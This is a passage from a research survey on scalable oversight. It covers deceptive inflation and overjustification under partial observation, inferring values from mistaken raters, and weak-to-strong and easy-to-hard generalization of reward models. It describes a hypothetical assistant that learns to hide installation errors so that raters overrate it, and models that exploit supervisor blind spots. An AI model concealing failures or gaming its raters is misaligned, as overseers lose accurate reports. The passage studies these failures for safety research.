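Friedl and colleagues take the evaluator's mistakes as given. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyzes mistakes that raters make because they often see only part of what an AI did. For example, the user of a chatbot that searches the web doesn't see the pages it read.

In this model, the AI produces a sequence of states with some true value, and the rater sees only an observation of it. The rater assigns a probability to each possible sequence and values the observation at the probability-weighted average of the sequences' values. The rater then chooses between two observations according to the Bradley-Terry formula, with these averages as the scores. If observations are deterministic and comparisons unlimited, a standard reward model learns exactly these averages, up to a constant. This is a mathematical version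 of naive approval. It is also fairly generous to raters, since real people are less consistent.

In one of their examples, a rater reads the log of an AI assistant installing CUDA, a package for running programs on graphics cards. The assistant can add an instruction that discards error messages. The following values are invented to keep the arithmetic short. The installation works half the time. Success is worth 10, a failure with a visible error −5, a hidden failure −6, and not trying 0. When the log doesn't mention CUDA, the rater thinks there is a 10% chance that the assistant hid a failure and a 90% chance that it never tried. The rater therefore values such a log at 0.1 × (−6) = −0.6.

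| Assistant's choice | True average value | Average value according to the rater |
|---|---|---|
| Install and show errors | 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−5) = 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Install and hide errors | 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−6) = 2.0 | 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−0.6) = 4.7 |
| Don't install | 0 | −0.6 |

Training on these ratings teaches the assistant to hide errors. To prevent this, the rater would have to believe that more than five in six silent logs hide a failure.

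Lang and colleagues call this *deceptive inflation*. A policy shows it if, compared with the truly best policy, it earns higher ratings and makes the rater overestimate by more on average. In the table, the average overestimate rises from 0 to 2.7. The definition doesn't require the AI to intend anything.

The other failure is *overjustification*, in which the AI gives up some true value to stop the rater from underestimating it. Suppose the assistant installs NumPy, a Python package, and always succeeds. By default the log shows nothing when the installation succeeds, but the assistant can print a long log instead. Success is worth 10, and having to read the long log subtracts 1. If the rater thinks a silent log is equally likely to mean that the assistant succeeded or that it skipped the job, a silent success is rated 5 and a verbose one 9. The assistant therefore learns to print the long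 log, even though a silent success is actually worth 10. Lang and colleagues compare this to a PhD student who spends an entire weekly meeting going over last week's work, leaving no time to plan the next week's.

They prove that, with deterministic observations, training on such ratings leads to at least one of these failures whenever the highest-rated policy is not truly best and the truly best policy is not highest-rated. The reason is simple arithmetic. For any policy,

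average rating = true average value + average overestimate − average underestimate

The highest-rated policy has a higher average rating than the best policy but a lower true value. It must therefore have a higher overestimate than the best policy, which is deceptive inflation, or a lower underestimate, which is overjustification. The theorem classifies the ways training on partial information can go wrong but does not predict how often it will.

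In experiments with simulated raters, the trained assistant switched between behaviors exactly where the theory predicted in the CUDA example, and with four exceptions in the NumPy example. This supports the calculations, but the researchers chose the simulated raters' beliefs, and real raters may not form beliefs in this way.

### Correcting for what the rater believes

If developers knew a rater's beliefs, they could try to work backwards from the ratings to the rater's values. In the CUDA example, the rater gives a silent log −0.6 and believes there is a 10% chance of a hidden failure. If not trying is worth 0 to the rater, a hidden failure must be worth −6. But the rater would give the same rating if both were worth −0.6, so the developers need another source for one of the two values.

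Lang and colleagues give a general condition for this problem. Even with unlimited comparisons and exact knowledge of the rater's beliefs, the choices cannot rule out any change to the values that averages to the same constant under every belief the rater forms. In their version of the CUDA example, a successful installation looks the same whether or not the assistant suppressed errors, so the choices determine only an average value for the two kinds of success. An inferred reward could put a very high value on success with suppressed errors, and the assistant would again learn to hide them. The NumPy example does not have this ambiguity.

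They tested the correction in four simulated settings where ordinary training had failed to find the best policy. It succeeded in three, although they attribute one success to luck because the theory predicted that some ambiguity remained. They also prove that, without ambiguity, a small error in the assumed beliefs causes only a small error in the inferred values. This is useful because nobody knows a rater's beliefs exactly, but the error can still be large in practice if the beliefs come close to leaving an ambiguity.

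People don't hold probabilities over whole sequences of events, and Hugh's trouble with the nanotechnology plan is that he reads all of it without understanding it. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, therefore describe beliefs in terms of features, which are the general properties that a rater cares about. Each feature i has a value R(i) to the rater. An action has the feature to some true strength, and the rater believes it has the feature to some possibly different strength:

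rating = sum over features of (believed strength × R(i))

true value = sum over features of (true strength × R(i))

The values R(i) are the same in both formulas, so if developers know the believed strengths, they can solve for the values using the ratings and then combine those values with the true strengths. The rater may have misjudged a feature because it was out of sight or because they lacked the competence to recognize it, as with a mathematical proof they cannot check.

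In the paper's coding example, the features are security vulnerabilities, syntax errors, simplicity and validity. An evaluator might miss a vulnerability in a valid piece of code. If the evaluator notices no vulnerability in any other piece either, the ratings contain no information about how bad vulnerabilities are, and the inferred value of a vulnerability might even be positive. One more piece of code in which the evaluator does notice a vulnerability is enough to fix this. If the evaluator gives 3 to the code with the missed vulnerability and −2 to code that differs only in that the vulnerability is obvious (these ratings are invented), the vulnerability must be worth −5. The corrected value of the first piece is then also −2, whereas an ordinary approval predictor would still predict 3.

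The method can recover a rater's values from ratings that are partly wrong. For this, it is enough that the true features of every possible action are a weighted sum of feature combinations that the rater believes they have seen. In another example, four stories are enough to work out how much a child likes each of four features, and fewer are needed if the developers already know how some of the values are related.

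For the nanotechnology plan this is quite encouraging, because Hugh would never have to understand it. He would only need to have rated other actions in which he recognized features such as danger, cost and usefulness. But Lang and Forré list a good deal that the developers must know:

- which features Hugh cares about
- how strongly each feature is really present in any action, including the plan
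- how strongly Hugh believes each is present in the actions he rates
- any limits on what his values could be, if the ratings alone don't settle them

The developers must also be right that Hugh's overall judgment is a weighted sum of the features. The second requirement is the most demanding, because developers who knew what the plan would do could tell Hugh.

Lang and Forré relax these requirements by allowing a substitute model of Hugh. The substitute must be able to represent every combination of true values and ratings that the correct model can, and the ratings must leave no ambiguity within it. They propose using the internal activations of a very capable AI model as the features. There is evidence that such models represent many human concepts linearly, so the features Hugh cares about might be weighted sums of activations. To represent Hugh's beliefs, the developers would run the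 same model with an instruction to think "like a typical human evaluator", or use a version from partway through training in the hope that it has similar blind spots.

They call this matching of beliefs the most speculative part of the proposal. Instructing the model to think like a person might change what it writes without changing its internal representation of the facts. A larger set of features is more likely to include everything Hugh cares about, but it may leave more for the ratings to determine. The proposal is theoretical, and its success would depend on the AI having concepts close to human ones, which would also make the direct translator in the SmartVault easy to learn.

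### Separating values from mistakes

Lang and Forré treat the rater's beliefs as something the developers supply. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that a learner can't instead infer Hugh's beliefs and values together if it has only his behavior and a preference for simple explanations. This result makes precise Christiano's point that a complete table of someone's behavior doesn't reveal what the person wants.

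They assume the learner already knows what a person would do in every situation. The learner then tries to explain this behavior with a reward function, which describes what the person values, and a *planner*, which describes how the person turns values into actions. The planner includes all the person's biases and false beliefs. An explanation fits if its planner, applied to its reward function, produces the observed behavior.

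Without further assumptions, any reward function fits any behavior, because a planner can ignore the reward function and always produce that behavior. A further result, based on earlier work by Everitt and colleagues, is that whatever an AI then does, its loss is at least half the worst possible loss under some reward function it cannot rule out.

The usual remedy would be to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation, known as Kolmogorov complexity. Applied to Hugh, who approves some bad plans because they are polished, the possible explanations include these:

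- Hugh wants plans that work, and polish sometimes fools him.
- Hugh values giving exactly the ratings he gives, and he never makes a mistake.
- Hugh values nothing, and these ratings are simply what he does.
- Hugh wants plans that fail, and he rates them in the way that best defeats his own wishes.

All of these explanations of Hugh's behavior predict the same ratings. The explanation that he never errs and the explanation that he values nothing are both close to the shortest possible, because any explanation must contain enough information to reproduce his behavior, and these add almost nothing to that. The explanation that he wants plans to fail is about as short as the sensible one, since it only reverses the sign of his values and then reverses it again in the planner.

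A learner might discover the patched rule, on which Hugh's rating is the plan's quality plus some credit for polish, and still be unable to tell whether the credit is a mistake or something he values. It is probably a mistake when he rates a business plan, though polish may be mainly what he wants in a wedding invitation. More ratings cannot settle the question, because both explanations predict the same ratings. The calculation with 1,000 ratings could separate the informed rule from the naive rule because those rules predict different ratings.

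The result doesn't hold for every programming language, because the length of a program depends on the language, and one could design a language in which the sensible explanation is the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann prove their results for languages in which a few basic operations, such as reversing a sign, take little code. They argue, but do not prove, that the sensible explanation is longer than the degenerate ones, because it would have to specify many details of human bias, such as why an irrelevant number seems to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. People in different cultures also disagree about what counts as irrational, and individuals sometimes disagree with their own earlier judgments. This argument is plausible, but the difficulty about reversed values doesn't depend on it.

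A pretrained language model may also have learned a usable concept of a mistake from its training text, so it would not have to rely on simplicity alone. The developers would still have to get the predictor to apply that concept to Hugh's ratings instead of predicting the ratings as they are, mistakes included.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a learner needs *normative assumptions*, which are assumptions about a person's values or planner that observation alone can't establish. They note that people often agree about when someone is being irrational, so people must share such assumptions. The standard reward model already includes the assumption that people's only errors are random, but this is too strong. Armstrong and Mindermann see more promise in starting from this assumption and then adjusting the planner to fit a person's systematic errors. Another option is Lang and Forré's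 belief model, which fixes what Hugh believes about each action, so whatever else affects his ratings must be his values.

A more modest assumption would be that Hugh's rating of an action counts for more after someone has explained the action to him. If he gives a polished plan 9 out of 10, then changes this to 3 after someone tells him it has a flaw, the learner would treat the 9 as a mistake. But his behavior alone shows only that he changed his mind. The explanation may have helped him understand the plan, or it may have misled him about a good one. Developers have to decide which explanations count, and this partly determines what informed approval means.

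## Experiments with weaker models in the place of human raters

The predictor in Theorem 5.1 fits its raters as well as possible, so it reproduces their learnable mistakes. A predictor trained in practice has limited data and starts from a network that has already learned a great deal, so it may reproduce fewer of them. To measure how many, researchers need cases where they know the truth and the rater gets it wrong. Such cases are expensive to collect with human raters, so many researchers instead use a small language model that makes its own mistakes.

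### A small model as the supervisor

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, introduced this design at OpenAI. They train three models for each task:

- **The weak supervisor** is a small pretrained model that they fine-tune on true labels for half of the training data. It then labels the other half, making some mistakes.
- **The strong student** is a much larger pretrained model that they fine-tune on the supervisor's labels.
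- **The strong ceiling** is another copy of the large model, fine-tuned on true labels.

They then compare the three models' accuracy on new questions, using a measure called *performance gap recovered* (PGR):

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

A student that copies its supervisor perfectly has a PGR of 0, and one that does as well as if it had seen true labels has a PGR of 100%. In one test, the supervisor was AlexNet, an early image-recognition network, which classified 56.6% of images correctly. A student built on a more capable vision model reached 64.2% after training on AlexNet's labels, and the ceiling was 74.9%. The PGR is therefore

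(64.2 − 56.6) / (74.9 − 56.6) = 7.6 / 18.3 ≈ 41.5%

The supervisor's labels correspond to Hugh's naive approval, and the true labels to Hugh's informed approval. A PGR near 0% would suggest that the predictor outputs naive approval, and a PGR near 100% that it outputs informed approval. But PGR is an average over all test questions, so a student could score 80% and still repeat all of its supervisor's mistakes on a particular kind of question.

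### Language tasks, chess and reward models

The main experiments used models from the GPT-4 family, the largest of which took about ten million times as much computation to pretrain as the smallest.

The language tasks were 22 standard datasets on subjects such as ethics, common sense and science, which the researchers converted to yes-or-no questions. Students almost always did better than their supervisors. When a model at about the level of GPT-2 supervised GPT-4, the student typically recovered about half the gap, and larger students tended to recover more.

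In **chess**, the models had to find the best move in a puzzle. PGR was close to zero with the smallest supervisors but could exceed 40% when supervisor and student were similar in size. Here larger students recovered a smaller share of the gap. Training through intermediate sizes, with each model labeling data for the next larger one, improved results. This helped only slightly on language tasks and not at all on reward models.

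The reward-model experiment is the closest to an approval predictor, and its results were the worst. Burns and colleagues used human comparisons that OpenAI had collected for training ChatGPT's reward models. A small reward model learned from half of the comparisons and predicted the choices in the other half, and a larger reward model trained on those predictions. The larger model usually recovered only about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%, even when the small model was not much smaller. First training the larger model to predict the text of the conversations, without showing it which answers people had preferred, added roughly 10 to 20 percentage points. When the researchers also stopped training at the best moment, the larger model recovered 30–40% of the gap, but finding that moment required the true labels.

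Burns and colleagues conclude that standard training on human feedback will probably scale poorly to superhuman models without further work. They do not explain why the results were so much worse for reward modeling than for language tasks.

The reward-model result is also less direct evidence about informed approval than it seems, because the "true labels" are human choices. If raters chose a confident wrong answer over a hesitant right one, a student that ranked the right answer higher would lose accuracy. Even a PGR of 100% would mean only that the student predicts the raters' choices as well as a model trained on them. The experiment measures how much of the raters' judgment a student can recover from a small model's imperfect imitation of it, and the student recovered little.

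### How much students copy

Counting how often the student and the supervisor give the same answer can reveal copying. Suppose the supervisor is right on 70 of 100 questions and the student agrees with it on 85. At most 70 of those shared answers can be right, so the student must have copied at least 15 mistakes. Burns and colleagues found that agreement was high in all three settings and often well above the supervisor's accuracy.

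Copying also increased during training. In the reward-model experiment, when the student was much larger than the supervisor, its accuracy on the true labels often rose and then fell within the first pass through the data. It apparently learned the task first and the supervisor's mistakes later. Stopping when accuracy peaked would have raised PGR by about 5 percentage points for reward models and 15 for language tasks. Developers without true labels could stop when the student best matches the supervisor on held-out questions, but on language tasks this gained only about 5 of the 15 points.

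More encouragingly, larger students agreed less with the supervisor's mistakes than smaller ones did, although they had more capacity to learn them. A small model's mistakes may be hard for a large model to represent, while the correct answer is readily available from pretraining. EleutherAI, a research group that works with open models, gives a Bayesian account in which the labels favor the supervisor's flawed rule but the student starts with a stronger prior for the true one. This is the same trade-off as in the example of Hugh's thousand ratings.

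Burns and colleagues tried to strengthen the student's prior with an extra term in the training objective, the *confidence loss*. The student normally trains to match the supervisor's probability that the answer is yes. With the confidence loss, its target is a mixture of that probability and its own current answer, rounded to yes or no:

target = (1 − α) × supervisor's probability + α × student's rounded answer

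If the supervisor gives a 30% probability of yes, the student leans towards yes, and α is 0.75 (its final value for the largest students), the target is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.825. Training then reinforces the student's disagreement with its supervisor. The researchers raised α gradually from zero over the first fifth of training, which gave the student time to learn from the labels first.

On language tasks with the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median performance gap recovered (PGR) from about 25% to nearly 80%, mainly because the student copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes. In a few cases, the student's answers matched the true labels more often than the labels it had trained on. For smaller students, the confidence loss did slightly worse than ordinary training.

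The confidence loss reinforces whichever answer the student already rates most likely, whether or not it is correct. That works well if pretraining has made the correct answer the most likely one. If the student initially predicts that people would be impressed by the nanotechnology plan, the confidence loss would make it predict naive approval with more certainty.

EleutherAI repeated the language experiments with much smaller open models, using the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen1.5 to supervise the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. The student beat its supervisor on all 21 datasets where there was room for improvement. The confidence loss did better than the standard loss on 16 of the 21, but the average improvement was not statistically significant (p = 0.135). Other changes, such as having the student relabel its own training data or discarding labels that conflicted with its internal representations,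 didn't help consistently. So the basic effect doesn't depend on OpenAI's models, though EleutherAI did not test reward models. EleutherAI also argues that even when a model generalizes well, someone has to verify this with a signal more reliable than ordinary human supervision.

### Unfamiliar data

In Burns and colleagues' experiments, the supervisor models labeled the same kind of data they had trained on. But Hugh has never rated anything like the nanotechnology plan, so his ratings of it may be much worse than usual. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) tested a similar situation by training the supervisor on one kind of data and having it label another.

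Supervisors trained on ordinary photographs then labeled photographs with 19 kinds of corruption. The student did worse than its supervisor on 11 of the 19. The experiments also covered three more natural shifts, including wildlife cameras in new locations and tissue images from new hospitals. Students recovered an average of 1.8% of the gap, compared with about 61% on ordinary photographs.

The effect was less clear for human preferences. A supervisor learned from comparisons of helpfulness and then labeled comparisons of harmlessness, and the student recovered 22% of the gap. Without this shift, the student recovered 23%, but with only a third as many training examples. The researchers measured quality by how often GPT-4o preferred the student's answers, so answers that GPT-4o overrates score too high.

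Jeon and colleagues improved these results by using several supervisors and learning how to weight each one. Training starts with examples on which all the supervisors agree, then adjusts the weights and the student together. With three supervisors, recovery rose from 1.8% to 16% on the shifted images and from 22% to 59% on the harmlessness comparisons. Even without true labels, the method usually gave the most weight to the best supervisor.

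This method depends on the supervisors making different mistakes. Three raters who are all impressed by the same technical vocabulary would agree on the nanotechnology plan, and the method would treat the plan as an easy example to learn from first.

A predictor may also be given actions unlike any in its training data. Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) studied this with reward models in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*. They used models with 1 to 2 billion parameters to supervise models with 8 billion on one dataset of human preferences. They then tested the larger models, without further training, on other datasets about the same broad quality, either helpfulness or harmlessness.

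Students that beat their supervisors on familiar data often did little better on new data. One student was 1.48 percentage points more accurate than its supervisor on the harmlessness dataset it had trained on, but only 0.52 points more accurate on another. A student trained with the confidence loss had a PGR of 1,537.5% on its own dataset, while its net score for transfer to a different dataset was slightly negative. (A PGR that large mostly shows that the supervisor and the ceiling were almost equally accurate, so the formula divided by a number close to zero.)

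Le and colleagues suggest that weak labels shift the student's internal representations towards features specific to one dataset. They therefore penalize the student when its representations move far from the pretrained model's. In one case this raised the student's advantage over its supervisor on a new dataset from 0.60 to 4.41 points. The method was best or tied for best in 41 of 60 comparisons, though one student that used it was still 2.61 points less accurate than its supervisor on new data.

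The remedy's success suggests that pretraining gives the student a notion of a good answer that transfers to other datasets better than what it learns from the labels. But the datasets come from different annotation procedures, and their raters may want different things, so a student that fails to transfer may still have correctly learned what the first dataset's raters wanted.

### Choosing which labels to trust

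Another approach is to discard the labels that are probably wrong. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) train a small network that takes the supervisor's internal activations at the last word of each answer and estimates whether the label is correct. They train this network on a dataset with known answers, apply it to a different dataset, and then train the student only on the labels it scores as most likely to be correct.

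The following accuracies, in percent, are averages over five sets of multiple-choice questions on science and social situations:

| Student | Supervisor | Student before training | After unfiltered labels | After trusted labels | After true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2, 13 billion parameters | 43.1 | 73.8 | 74.7 | 80.9 | 81.2 |
| Qwen3, 14 billion parameters | 52.6 | 79.4 | 86.0 | 87.1 | 87.0 |

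Training on trusted labels was about as good as training on true labels for both students. In five of the eight combinations of supervisor and student, the difference was not statistically significant, and in one, trusted labels did significantly better.

These numbers also show that a high PGR can mostly reflect what the student could do before training. The untrained OLMo2 student was already far better than its supervisor and would have had a PGR of 81%. Uzunoğlu and colleagues instead measure improvement over the untrained student. On this measure, unfiltered labels gave the OLMo2 student only 12% of the improvement that true labels did, and trusted labels gave it 96%.

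Developers can't read Hugh's activations, but they could use his stated confidence, his expertise or how long he took to rate an action. They would also need actions for which they know whether his ratings were right. The trust network worked on new questions in the same format but did worse on a different kind of task, for example when it was moved from multiple-choice questions to chess. Even a perfect filter might discard every rating Hugh gives to plans about plasma physics, and the predictor would then have to rate the nanotechnology plan from what it learned on easier actions.

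The most accurate rater is also not always the best one to learn from. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, prove this for linear students, which are much simpler than a fine-tuned language model. Such a student inherits the part of the supervisor's error that it can represent and filters out the rest. In one of their examples, the supervisors' average squared error is 5 in two situations, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other.

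One way to get these numbers is to split the supervisor's error of 5 into components of 4 and 1, and to assume the student would have an error of 2 even with true labels. If the student can represent only the small component, its error is 1 + 2 = 3. If it can represent only the large one, its error is 4 + 2 = 6, which is worse than the supervisor's. A rater who makes large mistakes that the student can't represent may therefore be a better teacher than one who makes fewer mistakes that are easy to learn.

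Li and Cai also prove that unlabeled examples, however many, can't always reveal which supervisor is better. They construct two cases in which the inputs and each supervisor's answers are the same, but the true labels differ. Training on the first supervisor's labels reduces the error by 3 in one case and increases it by 1 in the other. Some true labels are needed to tell the cases apart. The number needed to choose between supervisors depends on how many supervisors there are and how they differ, but not on the size of the student's representation.

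### Where the supervisor is unsure

Developers usually train a model for several goals at once, and these may conflict. *Super(ficial)-alignment* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2024) examined where a student model sacrifices one goal for another. In the first experiments, small GPT-2 models supervised larger student reward models, which learned to prefer harmless answers. The researchers then added a conflicting goal. In one version, the training objective also rewarded the student whenever it favored the harmful answer. In another, the student also learned from comparisons that favored helpfulness.

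The researchers looked at questions that the student got right without the conflict and wrong with it. They counted a model as knowing an answer if it gave that answer, when correct, a probability of at least 75%. Their *deception score* is the share of these newly wrong answers that were on questions the larger model knows and the supervisor doesn't. They found such cases in almost all their experiments, and the score rose with the difference in capability between the two models. Adding a model of intermediate size between them helped somewhat.

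The experiments don't show that the student was hiding anything. Yang and colleagues raise the possibility of deliberate mistakes, but the training objective suggests a simpler explanation. Let q be the supervisor's probability for the harmless answer. In the version that rewards harmful predictions, the extra term has a weight of 0.5. For a single example on which the student already favors the harmful answer, the objective is then lowest when the student gives the harmless one a probability of

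q / (1 + 0.5)

If q is 0.6, this is 0.4 and the student can settle on the harmful answer. If q is 0.9, it is 0.6, so training pushes the student back to the harmless one. The student can remain wrong only if q is below 0.75, which is also the main cutoff for deciding what the supervisor knows. The mistakes would therefore tend to be in the supervisor's areas of ignorance even if the student had no representation of what the supervisor knows. (The researchers report similar patterns with other cutoffs.)

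If the new mistakes were spread evenly, the score would also tend to rise with the student's capability, because a more capable student can correctly answer more questions that its supervisor can't.

The simpler explanation is still a concern for an approval predictor. If Hugh gives lukewarm ratings to plans he doesn't understand, those ratings constrain the predictor only weakly. Some other training goal, such as making answers more engaging, could then determine its scores for those plans, while its scores for plans Hugh can judge still look right.

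### Mistakes that are easy to predict

Burns and colleagues also tested how the kind of mistake affects what a student copies. They trained linear classifiers on a model's internal features for a set of science questions. The supervisor could use only some of the features, while the student could use all of them. This meant the student could reproduce the supervisor's answers exactly, including the mistakes, and it was little more accurate than the supervisor. When the researchers instead trained the student on true labels that they had flipped at random, keeping the overall error rate the same, it became much more accurate than its labels.

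They then combined the two kinds of mistake by randomly flipping some of the labels from a supervisor that used 300 features. The student reproduced the supervisor's systematic errors but not the random ones, so its accuracy was close to the supervisor's before the flips.

Fine-tuning whole language models produced a similar pattern. In one test, all the labels on the longest questions were wrong, and students learned this error much faster than they learned a small model's ordinary mistakes. In another, every question included a sentence stating the supervisor's answer, which made imitation trivial. The average PGR fell from about 20% to 0.2%. With the confidence loss, it fell from about 80% to 4.6%, although a few tasks still showed some improvement.

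These tests matter because human mistakes may be easier for a language model to predict than a small model's mistakes. Burns and colleagues call this a major difference between their experiments and the problem they want to solve. Their student models were not pretrained to imitate small models, but future models will probably be very good at predicting what people think and say, so the main results may be too optimistic. Burns and colleagues add that a small model's errors may also differ in type from a person's.

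A second difference is that the students had probably read human discussions of questions much like those in the tests. Nobody has written about metastable covalent plasma flux resonances, so a future model could know about them only through its own reasoning, and that knowledge might be harder to bring out. The AlexNet experiment partly addresses this difference, because its students saw no image labels during pretraining and still recovered about half of the gap.

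The evidence that students don't copy random errors is strong, since it comes from controlled tests and agrees with the calculation for Hugh's random slips. The evidence that they copy easily predicted errors is good for artificial mistakes, but the tests covered only a few types and included no human mistakes. Hugh's weakness for polish seems much more like the mislabeled long questions than like random flips, because polish is visible in the text and language models are trained on a great deal of writing meant to impress people. If so, a predictor trained on his ratings would probably learn to reward polish. It is less clear how much this would distort its score for the nanotechnology plan, because the predictor might learn the patched rule, under which the plan's score still depends mostly on its merits. Burns and colleagues suggest checking their results by having third-graders supervise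 the strongest models, which would replace a small model's mistakes with human ones.

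## Experiments that train on easy cases and test on hard ones

Hugh could avoid many of his systematic errors by rating only actions he understands. The predictor would then learn from correct ratings, but it would have to apply what it learned to actions that are harder to judge. Researchers call this *easy-to-hard generalization*.

Training on easy cases is more promising than training on a supervisor's mistakes, because correct ratings don't favor the naive rule. Friedl and colleagues proved that training can still produce the wrong rule, but they didn't show how often this happens, which experiments can measure.

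A good result would show that a pretrained network tends to learn a rule that also works for harder cases, but not that the network rates answers by whether they are true. Most of the hard questions in these experiments have known answers, often from an exam's answer key, so a network that predicts what a well-informed person would say can do as well as one that rates answers by whether they are true. Their outputs would differ only on questions where well-informed people are wrong or have no answer.

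### From third grade to college

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, compared three versions of a language model on hard questions. One had learned from easy questions with correct answers, one had learned from hard questions with correct answers, and one had received no examples at all. Their measure is *supervision gap recovered* (SGR):

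SGR = (easy − none) / (hard − none)

Each term is the accuracy of one version of the model on the hard questions. A hypothetical model that scored 50% with no examples, 58% after easy ones and 60% after hard ones would have an SGR of 8/10, or 80%. The baseline is the untrained model, so the measure excludes what the model could already do.

The questions covered school science, high-school and college science and mathematics, trivia that requires combining several facts, and math word problems. The researchers sorted them by difficulty in seven ways, including grade level, expert ratings and the number of reasoning steps. The main model, Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters, was either given eight or ten examples in its prompt or trained on 160.

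SGR was usually between 70% and 100%. Results were similar across most training methods, although fine-tuning on easy word problems transferred less well to hard ones. One of the methods is close to a small reward model because it learns a linear function that scores a candidate answer from the network's activations after the question and answer.

Training on easy examples sometimes worked better than training on hard ones. When 10% of the easy labels and 20% of the hard labels were wrong, a model trained on the easy examples did better on college questions than one trained on the hard examples. So Hugh may help the predictor more by rating only what he understands than by guessing about plasma physics.

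The benefit shrank as the difference in difficulty between the training and test questions grew. Eighth-grade questions used as examples in the prompt recovered 74% of the gap on college questions, and third-grade questions recovered 57%. The decline is gentle, but nobody knows how to measure the difficulty of the nanotechnology plan on the same scale.

Ten third-grade questions can't teach a model college physics, so Hase and colleagues think the examples bring out knowledge the model already has. To check whether the examples merely demonstrated the answer format, they substituted trivially simple questions in the same format, and concluded that format alone did not explain the results. If they are right, ratings of easy cases could bring out any knowledge of plasma physics that an approval predictor already has. However, Hase and colleagues could not rule out that the models had memorized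 some of the test questions during pretraining.

### Scoring harder mathematics

*Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2024) mainly studies reward models. The experiments used MATH, a collection of 12,500 competition problems in five levels of difficulty. The reward models were trained on solutions to problems at levels 1–3 and then scored solutions to problems at levels 4–5. An *outcome* reward model predicts whether a whole solution is correct, and a *process* reward model predicts whether each step is.

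A second model, also trained only on easy problems, wrote many solutions to each test problem. Each solution counted as a vote for its final answer, weighted by the product of its step scores. Suppose two solutions give the answer 12, with weights of 0.2 and 0.3, and a third gives 15, with a weight of 0.8. The answer 15 wins the weighted vote by 0.8 to 0.5, although 12 would win a simple majority vote.

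The weighted vote beat the simple majority, and its advantage was larger on hard problems. With 1,024 solutions per problem, a model with 34 billion parameters solved 52.5% of a test set covering all five levels. The approach also worked for code, where a reward model trained only on introductory problems chose the program it scored highest out of 16 for each harder problem. This raised the share of interview-level problems solved from 3.3% with a single program to 10.7%, and of competition-level problems from 0% to 3%.

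Sun and colleagues also used the process reward model to train a 7-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning. PPO and iterative DPO are two methods for doing this. The table gives the percentage of problems solved:

| Training | Levels 1–3 | Levels 4–5 |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 44.1 | 14.9 |
| PPO on easy problems, checking final answers only | 50.8 | 15.3 |
| PPO on all problems, with the reward model | 53.8 | 16.0 |
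| Iterative DPO on easy problems, with the reward model | 53.8 | 16.0 |
| Iterative DPO on all problems, with the reward model | 49.6 | 10.7 |

The test set had about 262 hard problems, judging by these percentages, so the rise from 14.9% to 16.0% is three more problems solved and the fall to 10.7% is eleven fewer. Almost all the improvement was on easy problems, where the researchers could check the answers. In the two runs that included hard problems, the reward model was the only source of feedback on them. One run improved slightly and the other got worse, so the reward model's scores were more useful for choosing among finished solutions than for training a model to write better ones.

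The researchers also decided when to stop training by measuring accuracy on a validation set that included hard problems with known answers. Developers could not do this for actions nobody can judge.

Mathematics is a favorable case for easy-to-hard generalization, because a hard solution may consist mostly of steps that are individually easy to check. Christiano hoped for this when he proposed that Hugh rate small steps instead of whole plans. Rating small steps would help with the nanotechnology plan only if the plan can be broken into steps that resemble ones Hugh has rated.

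### Learning the wrong rule from correct labels

In both of these studies, the hard questions differed from the easy ones mainly in difficulty. Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, also checked whether models learned unintended rules. They trained reward models on one dataset to choose which of two responses better followed an instruction, then tested them on another, using 69 pairs of datasets. In some pairs, the datasets were simply very different. In others, following the instruction conflicted with something that usually goes along with it.

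The largest model, LLaMA-30B, did well on many of the pairs in which the training and test tasks were simply different. After training on Python programming, it chose the better answer to US history questions 84% of the time. After training on easy visual puzzles, it was right on 75% of much harder ones. This suggests it had learned to recognize when a response follows an instruction. But after training on general instructions and exam questions, it preferred blatantly disobedient responses if the instruction mentioned a $100 reward for disobeying.

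Clymer and colleagues collected 15 pairs on which ordinary training generalized poorly:

- **Harder or better responses:** from easy to hard general instructions, from easy to hard coding problems, and from low-quality to high-quality responses.
- **A new subject or format:** from mathematics to predicting which comment in an online debate got more upvotes, from visual puzzles to US history, from history textbooks to historical fiction, and from general instructions to visual puzzles, ranking puzzles or answers in Spanish.
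- **A conflict with an unintended rule:** from pairs where the better response is shorter to pairs where it is longer, and from general instructions to cases that tempt the model with a common misconception, a user's mistake, a reward for disobeying, an AI's wish for survival or influence, or a correct answer when the instruction asks for a wrong one.

Two of the six easy-to-hard pairs in the full collection are on this list, so even a simple increase in difficulty caused problems in some subjects. The upvote task is weaker evidence, because a student who checked a sample of its labels agreed with only 61% of them.

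The reward models seemed to have learned something close to a preference for typical text. On test examples, they chose the response that was more predictable to the original language model 70% of the time, but the correct response only 66% of the time. The reason is less clear. The more predictable response was usually also the better one in training, so the models could have learned to choose it as a shortcut. But how accurate this shortcut was in training only weakly predicted whether a model would make the mistakes it leads to. Clymer and colleagues suggest instead that fine-tuning picks up features common in pretraining text, such as an agreeable persona, but they consider their evidence for this weak.

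The preference for typical text over obedience matches neither naive nor informed approval. Hugh can see at once that a response disobeys an instruction, and an offer of $100 would not make him approve of it. The training data contained too few cases in which the obedient response differed from typical text. Replacing about six of 650 training examples with examples from the test dataset changed the behavior completely for most pairs. The preference for shorter responses, however, persisted even when 10% of the examples came from the dataset where longer ones were better.

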